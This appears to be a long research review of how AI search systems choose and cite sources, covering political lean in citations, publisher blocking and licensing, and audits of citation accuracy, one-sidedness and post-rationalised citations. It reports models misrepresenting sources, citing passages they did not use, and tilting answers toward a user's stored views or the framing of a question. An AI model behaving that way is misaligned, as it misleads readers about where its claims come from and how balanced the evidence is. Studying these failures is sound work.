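A political lean in the citations may come from the search results. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary Google and Bing results also leaned left. Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues (2025), in *Search engines in polarized media environment*, found the same before the 2024 presidential election, though the extent depended on whether the query was about Democrats or Republicans. An AI system that simply cited the highest-ranked pages would reproduce this lean without adding to it. In the Icelandic audit, *Curated retrieval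 versus open web search in public AI information services*, however, 57% of the citations that could be scored went to outlets with right-leaning audiences.

To remove the search engine's influence, Hagar gave the six models, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, the same ten articles as search results for each of five questions in October 2026. Three articles came from left-leaning publishers, three from the centre and three from the right, and the tenth made a false or conspiratorial claim. Hagar took the first three articles each answer cited, subtracted the number of left-leaning ones from the number of right-leaning ones, and divided by the number of articles.

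With nothing stored about the user, all six models scored below zero, from −0.10 for Claude Fable 5.1 to −0.36 for GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of −0.33 means that left-leaning articles outnumber right-leaning ones by one in every three articles. The models added a left lean to a nearly balanced set of pages. The experiment doesn't show why. The left-leaning articles may have answered the questions better, or the outlets' names alone may have influenced the models.

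The Claude models also cited more of the ten articles than the GPT models did, averaging between 6.4 and 7.3 compared with between 2.6 and 3.1. A reader can see most of what the search returned when a model cites seven of ten articles, but not when it cites three.

Stored notes about the user's politics changed the list too. When a note identified the user as a Republican, the first three citations moved right by an average of 0.125, about the same as replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. When a note described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited it. Zhang and colleagues collected their answers in private browsing windows with ChatGPT's memory turned off.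 This makes the systems easier to compare, but people with a long history on a system may see different sources.

An outlet's political leaning is also a poor guide to which parties and issues an answer will mention. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* counted these mentions directly. In the days before the 2024 European and American elections, the researchers sent neutral queries such as "european parliament parties" to four search engines, and similar questions to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. In Europe, the radical right's share of mentions in Google's results was 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls and 17 points higher than its share of media coverage. In the United States, 83% of the issue mentions in Google's results were of issues that mattered more to Republican voters.

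This may still be consistent with the audits in which Google leans left, because a left-leaning newspaper may write about the radical right constantly, mostly to criticise it. The researchers didn't measure whether the mentions were favourable. They also collected only 205 chatbot answers, compared with about 4,360 pages of search results. In Europe, ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than the polls would predict, though not more than the radical right's share of media coverage would. The version they tested, GPT-4o, had no access to the web, so any tilt in its answers came from what it learned in training, and there would have been no citations to audit.

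### The searches and pages behind the links

Miyazaki and Thompson asked models the same question about each 2026 Senate race every day and collected more than 15,750 answers. They traced what the models searched for, which pages the searches found and which pages the models cited.

Some of the differences in what the models cited seem to follow from what they searched for. GPT, which searched mainly for the candidates' positions, took about a quarter of its citations from government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth from the candidates' own campaign sites. Claude, which searched for polls five times as often as for positions, relied mainly on news, along with Wikipedia and polls. It almost never cited a campaign or government site. Grok searched for a wide range of topics, including the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

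A leaning score would miss most of this. A candidate's own website is about as partisan as a source can be, but it isn't a news outlet, so an audit like Yang's would include it in the 91% of citations that get no score. Two answers could also have the same average leaning even if one covered the candidates' promises and the other covered who was ahead.

GPT used the Associated Press more than any other news outlet, while Claude used Yahoo most, Gemini used PBS and Grok used the *New York Times*. Yahoo republishes articles from many other outlets, so a link to it may lead to a story from a different newsroom. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events, more often than any site that combines polls.

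Most pairs of models that answered the same question on the same day had less than 10% of their sources in common. Two answers that cite five sources each and share one have 11% in common, or one source in nine. The audit in *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) also found little overlap among Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini, which are all Google products. This doesn't necessarily contradict Carragher's finding that AI systems rank outlets similarly, because that finding is about totals over many answers. Two systems can both cite Reuters often and still choose different pages for any one question.

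Low overlap means that no single list of sources can represent what the web offers on a race, which readers can check by asking two systems the same question. It doesn't mean that any of the models is biased, because many pages report the same facts.

Citations alone don't show which sources a system saw but left out. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measured the share of search results that each platform cited. It ranged from 1.7% to 34.0% in records of real use and from 10.6% to 40.0% in controlled tests, so every platform left at least 60% of its results uncited.

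The cited sites were more popular, on average, than the search results as a whole. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that most AI systems cited less popular sites than Google did. Both findings could be true if the systems' own searches return many obscure sites and the models then cite the better-known ones.

A model may never have opened some of the results it didn't cite. Strauss and colleagues tried to count the pages that models did use but didn't credit. Their "attribution gap" is the number of relevant pages in a system's log minus the number it cites. In spring 2025, the median gap was five pages for Perplexity's Sonar models and four for Gemini, which gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. The median for GPT-4o was zero, but they attribute this to its logs, which they suspect OpenAI of trimming. Among models answering the same question, each extra page visited was associated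 with 0.19 to 0.45 extra citations.

Strauss and colleagues call the gap "exploitation" because publishers lose credit for work that the systems used. Their count probably overstates the problem, because they treat every page in the log as relevant, and a model may open a page that contains nothing worth citing.

The leaning of the pages a model read but didn't cite matters more for detecting bias than their number. Suppose the log lists ten pages read for an answer about smartphone bans, and the answer cites five of them, four in favour of a ban and one against. If the other five all opposed a ban, only 40% of the pages the model read were in favour, but if they all supported one, 90% were. Strauss and colleagues counted the uncited pages but didn't score which way they leaned.

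### Pages that a system may not cite

Publishers can also try to keep their pages out of AI answers. They can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages automatically, not to fetch certain pages, but crawlers can ignore the request. Few sites across the web as a whole try to block AI search. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 6.0% disallowed Perplexity's crawler and 6.5% disallowed the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users, compared with 4.0% for Google's ordinary crawler.

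News sites are much more restrictive. According to *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), 61.3% of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file named at least one AI crawler in it, compared with 12.3% of misinformation sites. Some of these rules may apply only to crawlers that collect training data, which wouldn't stop a system from citing the site. Others cover both training and citation. For example, Google-Extended, a control listed in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), governs whether Google may use a site's content to train Gemini and as a source for its answers.

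Blocking may leave AI systems with worse sources. *Voters are using AI to fact check* (2026), a newsletter article, argues that it creates a growing opportunity for anyone who can flood the web with material written for AI systems, which could include partisan sites posing as local news. The article also mentions a Forum AI finding that about 15% of chatbot answers cited at least one state-controlled foreign outlet.

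Yang's figures are more reassuring, since low-quality outlets received only about 4% to 10% of the news citations that had a quality score. But those figures are from 2025 and mostly concern uncontested subjects asked about in many different ways. Citations can also depend heavily on the language of the question. Carragher found that state-controlled outlets received 16.7% of the citations of a country's own news outlets when users asked in the national language, but 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China accounted for most of the difference.

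Blocking can keep a news outlet out of an AI tool's answers. *Revealed* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Public Policy Research, describes a small test of four AI tools on 100 news queries. The BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet, did not appear in any of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. The BBC had tried to block AI companies from using its content, so its absence doesn't show that ChatGPT rated it as unreliable or partisan. An OpenAI spokesperson said in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* that the company respects the choice of publishers that don't allow their content to be used.

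Perplexity used the BBC as a source for 36% of the queries, although *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the BBC blocks its crawlers. Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of cases, while Google's Gemini didn't cite it at all. Google-Extended might explain this difference, since that control applies to Gemini but not to AI Overviews, which draw on Google's ordinary search index.

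A publisher that has blocked an AI company's crawler can reappear in its model's answers after a licensing deal. While the *Guardian* was still blocking OpenAI's crawler, a journalist for the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT’s responses change* asked ChatGPT for the newspaper's headlines and got the reply that it couldn't retrieve them. The *Guardian* later signed a licensing deal with OpenAI, as Press Gazette reported in February 2025. In IPPR's test a year later, it was ChatGPT's most common source, appearing in 58% of answers. The deal probably helped, but it can't fully explain the result, because the *Guardian* was also the most common source in Gemini, at 53%.

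Other outlets fit the same pattern. Digital Watch's *AI news needs ‘nutrition labels’, UK think tank says* also names the *Financial Times* as a licensed outlet. In Yang's data, the newspaper was the third most cited news source for OpenAI's models, with 7.0%, but wasn't among the top 20 for Google or Perplexity. The Associated Press, GPT's main news outlet in the Senate races, has announced a deal to share its election data with OpenAI, according to the Pew Research Center. OpenAI's models were already citing it heavily in early 2025, so that deal is at most part of the reason they cite it so often. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found that some news sites block all the popular AI crawlers except one, because of a licensing agreement.

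In IPPR's test, ChatGPT cited the *Telegraph* in 4% of its answers, the *Sun* in 1% and the *Daily Mail* in none. All three papers lean right, so an auditor who scored the links would find a marked tilt to the left. The links alone would not show the cause, which might be the wording of the searches, the ranking of the results, the model's choice among them, the papers' own restrictions or OpenAI's contracts with their competitors.

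## Does the answer represent its cited sources fairly?

Even well-chosen sources can lead to a misleading answer if the model misreports them. This can happen in four ways, some harder to notice than others because a checker has to read more to find them. The examples in this table are invented.

| Failure | What the source contains | What the answer says | What a checker must read |
|---|---|---|---|
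| Unsupported sentence | The price of lockable phone pouches | "Phone bans reduce bullying." | The cited passage |
| Overstated sentence | "Results rose slightly at the 12 schools we studied." | "Phone bans raise exam results." | The cited passage, closely |
| Dropped qualification or dissent | The same rise, then a warning that the 12 schools also hired extra teachers that year | "Results rose slightly at 12 schools that banned phones." | The rest of the page |
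| One-sided whole | Several pages, each with findings for and against a ban | True sentences, all in favour | Every cited page and the whole answer |

The overstated sentence turns a past-tense finding about 12 schools into a present-tense claim about all bans, and it leaves out "slightly". A hurried reader may well accept it because the page reports that results went up. The sentence about 12 schools matches its passage exactly, but a reader who doesn't know about the extra teachers will probably credit the ban with the whole rise.

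### The failures in real answers

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an early 2025 test of a more basic skill, whether AI search tools could name the right source at all. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, although an ordinary Google search found each article within the first three results. The test didn't measure how fairly the tools summarised articles they had correctly identified.

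A few months later, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC studied this in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists at 22 broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to questions about the news, generated by the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The answers included all four failures.

Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule in Hungary as authoritarian and illiberal, but the *Tagesschau* page it cited doesn't describe it that way. Copilot stated as a fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, citing an interview in which the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra gave this as his opinion.

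ChatGPT changed the meaning of a statistic by dropping a qualification. It wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, or 11%. According to the source, scientists had recorded 219 events but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail. Climate change had intensified 25 of those 29, or 86%. Copilot used an article about a radio debate but reported only one of the two opposing views.

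An answer can also be one-sided because its sources are. When asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy. These didn't mention the two constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office, so the answer left them out too. Gemini may have reported these sources fairly, and the fault lay in choosing them.

45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The journalists found significant problems with sourcing in 31% of answers, with accuracy in 20%, with missing context in 14% and with opinions presented as facts in 6%. The sourcing figure includes answers that gave no links, and much of it comes from Gemini, which had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers. None of the other three exceeded 24%.

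Answers to contested questions were fairly poor even when sourcing problems weren't counted. Significant problems affected 40% of answers on whether Orbán is a dictator and 38% on whether climate change is getting better, compared with 9% on how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. But the rate was 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, a factual question about a fast-moving story, so disagreement isn't the only thing that makes questions hard to answer well.

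The raters may have been strict because they were judging how AI companies had treated their own employers' journalism. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and the EBU accepts that differences between raters probably explain some of this range. The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. In the BBC's set, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%.

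Those assistants are now well out of date. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reported that the EBU and its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. However, in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the 2025 figures. Missing context may have outlasted some of the factual errors. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, describes chatbots that get facts right but fail on context and judgement.

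### Correct citations, misleading summary

Suppose a system reads three pages about phone bans. Each page reports two findings, and the answer includes one of them.

| Page | Finding in the answer | Finding left out |
|---|---|---|
| E, a study of 60 schools | Teachers reported fewer interruptions after a ban. | Exam results did not change. |
| F, a national survey | Most parents support bans. | Most pupils oppose them. |
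| G, a study of phone use | Pupils used their phones less during school hours. | They used them more in the evening, so their daily total did not change. |

The answer has three sentences, each with a link to the right page, so citation recall and precision are both 100%. Someone who read only the answer would probably conclude that bans are effective and popular, but if they then read the three pages, they would probably think the evidence was mixed.

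A sentence-by-sentence check passes this answer because the checker only looks at whether the cited page supports each sentence. The finding about exam results isn't in the answer, so the checker never considers it. Checking one sentence at a time also gives the checker no reason to notice that all three omissions favour the same side. A rule against leaving out important context doesn't help much either. A strict rater might object to the sentence from page G, but "Most parents support bans" is a fair report of what parents think, even though it leaves out what their children think.

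To catch the problem, a checker has to work from the pages to the answer instead, listing the findings on each page and counting how many the answer includes. Here, it includes all three that favour a ban and none of the three that don't. This check is much harder with real pages, because a long article may contain hundreds of statements and any summary will leave out nearly all of them, so someone has to decide which ones mattered.

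### Scoring a whole answer

In *DeepTRACE*, Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure both the accuracy of citations and the balance of whole answers. They tested ordinary AI search and "deep research" modes, in which a system searches repeatedly and writes a long report. They used a language model, GPT-5 by default, for most of the judgements.

The model first splits an answer into statements and marks each one as relevant to the question or as filler. On debate questions, it also labels whether each statement agrees with, disagrees with or is neutral toward the side the question implies. Separate software downloads the full text of the listed sources. It failed for about 15% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages, and Venkit and colleagues excluded those sources from any calculation that needed the text.

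They then build two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. In the citation table, a tick means that the statement cites the source. In the support table, a tick means that the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. If a cell has a tick in both tables, the citation is accurate. Two of the scores are:

citation accuracy = cells ticked in both tables / cells ticked in the citation table

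citation thoroughness = cells ticked in both tables / cells ticked in the support table

In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The support table has ten ticks, so the answer's thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. The table also shows when no listed source supports a statement, which is a more serious fault than citing the wrong one.

DeepTRACE scores one-sidedness as yes or no. An answer is one-sided unless it contains at least one statement on each side. The answer drawn from pages E, F and G would score 100% for accuracy, but DeepTRACE would correctly mark it as one-sided because it contains nothing against a ban.

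Adding "Some pupils dislike bans", with a link to page F, would be enough to avoid this verdict. The earlier invented answer, with four sentences for a ban and one against, isn't one-sided under this rule, and neither is an answer with 20 for and one against. The rule can also be too harsh, since it counts an answer made up entirely of neutral statements as one-sided.

Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems. Of these, 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of contentious issues. The table gives results as of 27 August 2025 for five deep research modes and for GPT-5's ordinary web search.

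| System | One-sided answers to debate questions | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 54.7% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat Deep Research | 63.1% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 63.1% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 80.1% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 web search | 69.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |

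GPT-5 Deep Research had the most accurate citations and the fewest unsupported statements, but it gave one-sided answers to more than half of the debate questions. YouChat and Perplexity were equally one-sided, although YouChat's citations were 14 percentage points more accurate. Among these six systems, citation accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of balance.

The wording of the questions makes the one-sidedness figures hard to interpret. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", which invites a one-sided answer. When Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5 Deep Research why we should ban bottled water and then why we should not, each report mostly argued for the side in the question. The report against a ban mentioned a university where the number of plastic bottles thrown away rose by 8.5% after bottled water was banned, because students bought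 other drinks.

Venkit and colleagues regard this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. But the user may have been asking for only one side's arguments, for example to prepare for a debate. The figures also don't show how often these systems would give a one-sided answer if asked neutrally whether to ban bottled water.

DeepTRACE also doesn't check whether the answer is as balanced as its sources, so its score can't show whether Copilot read pages from only one side or read both sides and left one out of the answer.

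Some of the other figures need caution too. Perplexity's reports averaged about 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or roughly six citations per report. If 58% of those were accurate, a typical report had three or four accurate citations. But only about seven statements per report counted as relevant, and if 97.5% of those had no support, few reports contained a relevant statement that was supported. Both figures could be right only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the model had marked as filler, or if a few unusual reports distorted the averages. Copilot's figures have the same problem.

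Venkit and colleagues summarise citation accuracy in deep research as 40–80%, but they give Gemini's as 50.3% in one place and 40.3% in another, and GPT-5's web search falls below that range. They used a model to judge whether sources supported the answers' claims. Its judgements agreed only moderately with people's, with a correlation of 0.62 over 100 checks, and they relied on it for about 80,000 checks. The finding that these systems often lacked support for what they wrote is probably safe, but small differences between the systems mean little.

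### When the sources contradict one another

A citation can support a sentence even when another page the model read contradicts it. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Perplexity in September 2025. Asked whether we should all get vaccinated, Perplexity answered that everyone should. Some of the pages it had retrieved supported this, but the answer left out exceptions described in others, such as people with severe allergies.

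Earlier measures usually count a claim as supported if any page supports it. ConflictScore checks each claim in an answer against every page separately and records whether the page supports the claim, contradicts it or is irrelevant. A claim is in conflict if at least one page supports it and at least one contradicts it. For a claim that *S* pages support and *C* pages contradict:

ratio = *C* / (*S* + *C*)

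The method produces two scores, the share of claims in conflict and the average ratio across all claims. Lower is better for both. Suppose an answer makes three claims. Three pages support the first and one contradicts it, for a ratio of 0.25. Two pages support the second and two contradict it, for a ratio of 0.5. All four pages support the third, for a ratio of 0. Two of the three claims, or 67%, are in conflict, and the average ratio is 0.25.

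A model can improve its scores by acknowledging the disagreement. If it writes "Exam results rise after bans" and one page in four reports no rise, the claim is in conflict. If it writes "Most studies found a rise in exam results, but one did not", each of the four pages supports part of the sentence. ConflictScore counts partial support as support, so the claim is no longer in conflict. Under the same rule, some overstatement also goes unpenalized, because a page reporting that most teachers support bans partially supports the claim that almost all of them do.

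Liu and colleagues gave three models sets of pages that disagreed on 100 controversial subjects and asked for three-paragraph reports. About half of the claims in the reports were in conflict: 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B. Asking the models to be cautious and consider all perspectives lowered these figures by only one or two percentage points. Much more detailed instructions to attribute claims and point out conflicts worked little better for the GPT models and raised Qwen's figure to 56%.

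ConflictScore may explain part of this disappointing result. A model that follows the detailed instructions may write that one study found a rise and another found none. This is a fair account, but ConflictScore may split it into two claims, each contradicted by some page. A report could therefore become more balanced and get a worse score.

ConflictScore also treats all pages as equally reliable. If nine climate studies support a claim and a conspiracy website denies it, the claim counts as in conflict, and the model can improve its score by including the website's view. Boykoff and Boykoff criticised newspapers for a similar practice. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues told models about conflicts in their sources and asked them to answer again. With this feedback, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers to questions with conflicting sources and changed only 5 of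 171 right answers to wrong ones. But one model correctly answered that chewing gum is legal in Singapore, although importing and selling it are not, and then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking pages contradicted it.

ConflictScore and DeepTRACE detect different problems. The answer based on pages E, F and G would get a 0 from ConflictScore, the best possible score, because unchanged exam results don't contradict what teachers said about interruptions. DeepTRACE would mark it as one-sided. An answer that stated one disputed claim on each side as fact would pass DeepTRACE's test for balance but do badly on ConflictScore.

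### Where the errors enter

Many research systems divide the work among several language-model agents. Searchers summarise pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the final report from the notes, so the orchestrator may be summarising a summary of a summary. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as people whisper it along a line.

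One test compared each agent's sentences with the material that agent had received, rather than only comparing the final report with the web. It counted a sentence as a hallucination if the material didn't fully support it, whether the claim was invented or overstated. Other mistakes were citation errors, such as relying on a note that had no source or omitting one of the links a sentence needed. The test's verdicts matched human raters' verdicts on 76% of a sample of 50 sentences.

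Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to three open-source systems, using 20 research tasks. Agents that summarised one page at a time were the most reliable. In MS-Agent, only 0.9% of the sentences in such summaries contained a mistake. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the mistake rate was 3.8% for passages copied from single pages, but 62.0% for summaries that combined all the results of a search. AI-Q's researcher agent, which also combined sources, made mistakes in 70.8% of its sentences, and 79% of these were hallucinations, so more than half of its sentences went beyond the material it had been given.

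This is a problem for contested questions, because answering them means combining pages that disagree. But the task may not be the only reason the researcher agent did so badly, since it also ran on a smaller model than the orchestrator. TrajectoryKit used the same small model throughout, and its orchestrator often cited real sources for invented statistics.

Hirsch and colleagues also traced faulty sentences in the final reports to the agents that introduced the errors. They attributed 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 52.6% in MS-Agent's and all of those in TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator. In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator made relatively few mistakes per sentence, but it wrote or edited the final text, which left out many of the other agents' sentences.

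The tracing method probably exaggerates the orchestrator's share of the errors. It starts with the final report, works backwards and stops at the first agent whose sentence fails the test. If a researcher misread a page and the orchestrator then dropped the link, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors in AI-Q were citation mistakes of this sort, in which the sentence matched the notes.

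Two simple changes to AI-Q seemed to help. One gave the orchestrator passages copied from the pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Across 50 tasks, each change raised citation recall from about 65% to 70%. The standard errors were about four points, so chance could explain much of that gain. Copied passages also raised precision from 88% to 94%, which fits the finding that errors enter when agents rewrite several sources together. But these measures would not detect an orchestrator that received accurate notes from both sides and used only those from one side.

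### Do the links predict the slant?

An auditor can't infer from left-leaning links alone that a system's answers lean left too. A model could also use pages E, F and G to write an answer with these findings: exam results did not change after bans, most pupils oppose them, and pupils use their phones as much each day as before. This answer would have the same three links as the favourable one and equally accurate citations, but it would argue for the other side. Any score calculated from the links alone would be the same for both answers.

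Real answers may rarely diverge from their sources this much. If most pages take a side and models usually follow them, the leaning of the cited pages could predict the slant of the answer fairly well. The audits don't settle this, because Yang's leaning scores describe outlets, and DeepTRACE labels statements without scoring the leaning of their sources.

A direct test would need both kinds of score for the same answers. For each answer, a researcher could subtract the number of statements against a proposal from the number in favour and divide by the total. The invented answer with four sentences for a ban and one against would score (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The researcher could then check how closely these scores follow the average leaning of the links. Scoring the stance of each cited page, not just its outlet, would also help.

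The questions would have to be worded neutrally, because GPT-5 argued different sides in its two reports on bottled water depending on the question. A simpler experiment, based on those reports, would be to ask a system for the case for a ban and the case against it, then compare the leanings of the outlets it cites. If the leanings are similar, they are weak evidence of either answer's slant.

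## Did the cited source produce the sentence?

Links can also be a poor guide to an answer's slant because the linked pages may have had little influence on the text. Suppose a model writes "Exam results rise after phone bans" from its training and then finds a page that supports the claim. The citation is accurate, but the page didn't cause the answer to favour a ban, so it would be wrong to blame the slant on the model's choice of sources.

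### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Post-rationalisation fails the causal condition because the model reaches the statement some other way, usually from knowledge learned in training, and then attaches a document to it.

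In their capital-of-Germany example, document 1 gives Berlin as the capital, while document 2 mentions only that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model answers "Berlin" in every case below.

| How the model got there | Document it cites | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It took the answer from document 1. | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It answered from training, then found that document 1 agrees. | 1 | Yes | No |
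| It answered from training, then looked for the word "Berlin". | 2 | No | No |

A reader could catch only the third case, by opening the link and finding nothing about capitals.

Some researchers would not require a citation to meet the causal condition. *Citation Failure* (2025) distinguishes corroborative attribution, in which the source supports the statement, from contributive attribution, in which the source affected the output, and treats the first as the goal of citations. Corroborative attribution is enough for checking a fact, but it can't explain why an answer is slanted.

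### Planting words in another passage

The nightlife case suggests an experiment. If a model sometimes picks citations by matching words, a researcher should be able to lure a citation to the wrong document by putting the right words there. Wallat and colleagues tried this on Command R+ in 2024, using real questions that Wikipedia can answer:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and marks which words each citation covers.
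2. The researchers copy some of those words, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for the copied words.

Adding the words "Emperor penguin" to the end of an unrelated passage doesn't make it evidence about which penguin is the biggest, so a model that chose citations for their meaning would ignore those words. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else. Matching words therefore often attracted a citation when the passage was on a related subject, but rarely did so on their own.

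A citation that changes this easily is poor evidence of where a sentence came from, but that doesn't mean the sentence came from training. Command R+ may have taken the answer from the original passage both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. Wallat and colleagues also had to assume that the planted words didn't change how the model arrived at its answer. They could have confirmed this only by examining the model's internals.

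### What happens with nothing planted

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, and told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation. In one case, when they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

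Khan and Bhuyan also added a control that the original experiment lacked. A model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so they ran the test without the planted words and subtracted:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

In their main version, the passage is one that the model retrieved but didn't cite. The second share is then zero by design, because removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always chose its most likely next word, so it would repeat its original answer. In another version, they replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question before planting the words. This version needed a real control, in which models cited the replacement passage without planted words in only 0.2% of cases.

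| Question set | Citations that moved (main version) | Effect of planting (main version) | Effect with a passage from another question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 2.1% |

The first three sets use Wikipedia. Khan and Bhuyan's overall figure of one unfaithful citation in seven is close to the rate for two of them, but QAMPARI's rate is nearer one in eleven. RAGTruth uses other web pages, which makes it the most like AI search, and it had by far the lowest rate of unfaithful citations. Its answers were also longer, and four sets are too few to tell which of these differences mattered.

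The control showed that one high rate was an artefact, not evidence of post-rationalisation. In a third version, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The new answer cited that passage somewhere in 79% to 90% of cases. Without the planted words the figure was 100%, because they had picked the passage on the basis that the answer cited it, so planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. When they counted only citations for the sentence they had copied the words from, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points, though three of the four sets had too few questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage, but they counted citations for the copied words, so this artefact doesn't explain it.

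The 14% and 57% results come from very different models given different instructions, so 14% is not a corrected version of 57%, even though both come from Natural Questions and the same kind of passage. Command R+ has 104 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while the Qwen model has about 7 billion. Cohere also trained Command R+ specifically to give cited answers. Command R+ could attach several citations to the same words, so it could cite the altered passage as well as the original, whereas Qwen had to choose one.

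The two studies also counted differently. Wallat and colleagues included only the new answers that repeated the copied words, which were 63% to 70% of the total. If no citation moved in the rest, their 57% would be 36% to 40% of all answers. Khan and Bhuyan included every answer, because the words came back in 60% to 74% of cases even with nothing planted. Even at 36% to 40%, the gap between the two studies is wide, and it could come from the model, its training or the instructions.

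Both studies may overstate the problem. The altered passage does contain the words the researchers planted, so a model told to answer from its passages might be following that instruction when it cites one. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility but didn't check by hand how often it happened.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether rewarding search agents for correct final answers, a common way to train them, makes their citations more faithful. They compared three agents trained this way, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, with the Qwen model all three were built from, using all four sets. None improved detectably, and R-Search was three points worse on RAGTruth. The study could probably have detected a change of seven points but might have missed a smaller one.

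The result is unsurprising, because an agent that answers correctly and cites the wrong passage gets the full reward. But the agents had learned to run their own searches and here had to use five fixed passages, so they might cite differently in normal use.

### Changing a fact in the passage

Changing a passage is a more direct way to test whether it produced a sentence. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for a number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false number must have used the passages, while one that still gives the original number probably relied on knowledge from training.

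For instance, when passages about the Seljuk Empire were altered to give its starting date as 1866, the model wrote the true date, 1037, but still cited those passages. When passages about the first iPhone were altered to date it to 1967, the model wrote 1967 and cited them. The iPhone answer is wrong, but its citation is faithful because the model took the date from the cited passages.

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, gave the original number in only 1.2% of cases. The four largest did so more often:

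| Model | Claims from trained-in knowledge | Of these, share with a citation | Share of other claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

These models were about as likely to cite passages they hadn't used as passages they had, so readers could infer almost nothing from a citation about whether a model had used the passage. In the great majority of cases, though, the models did take the number from the passages.

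Abbas and colleagues used software that judges whether a passage supports a claim, and it distinguished the two kinds of claim no better than chance. They explain that a model answering from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This explains ordinary use well, but it doesn't fit their own experiment, in which the cited passage contained a different number. A careful human reader would have noticed that the passage on the Seljuks gave 1866, but would find no such discrepancy when the passage and the model's memory agree.

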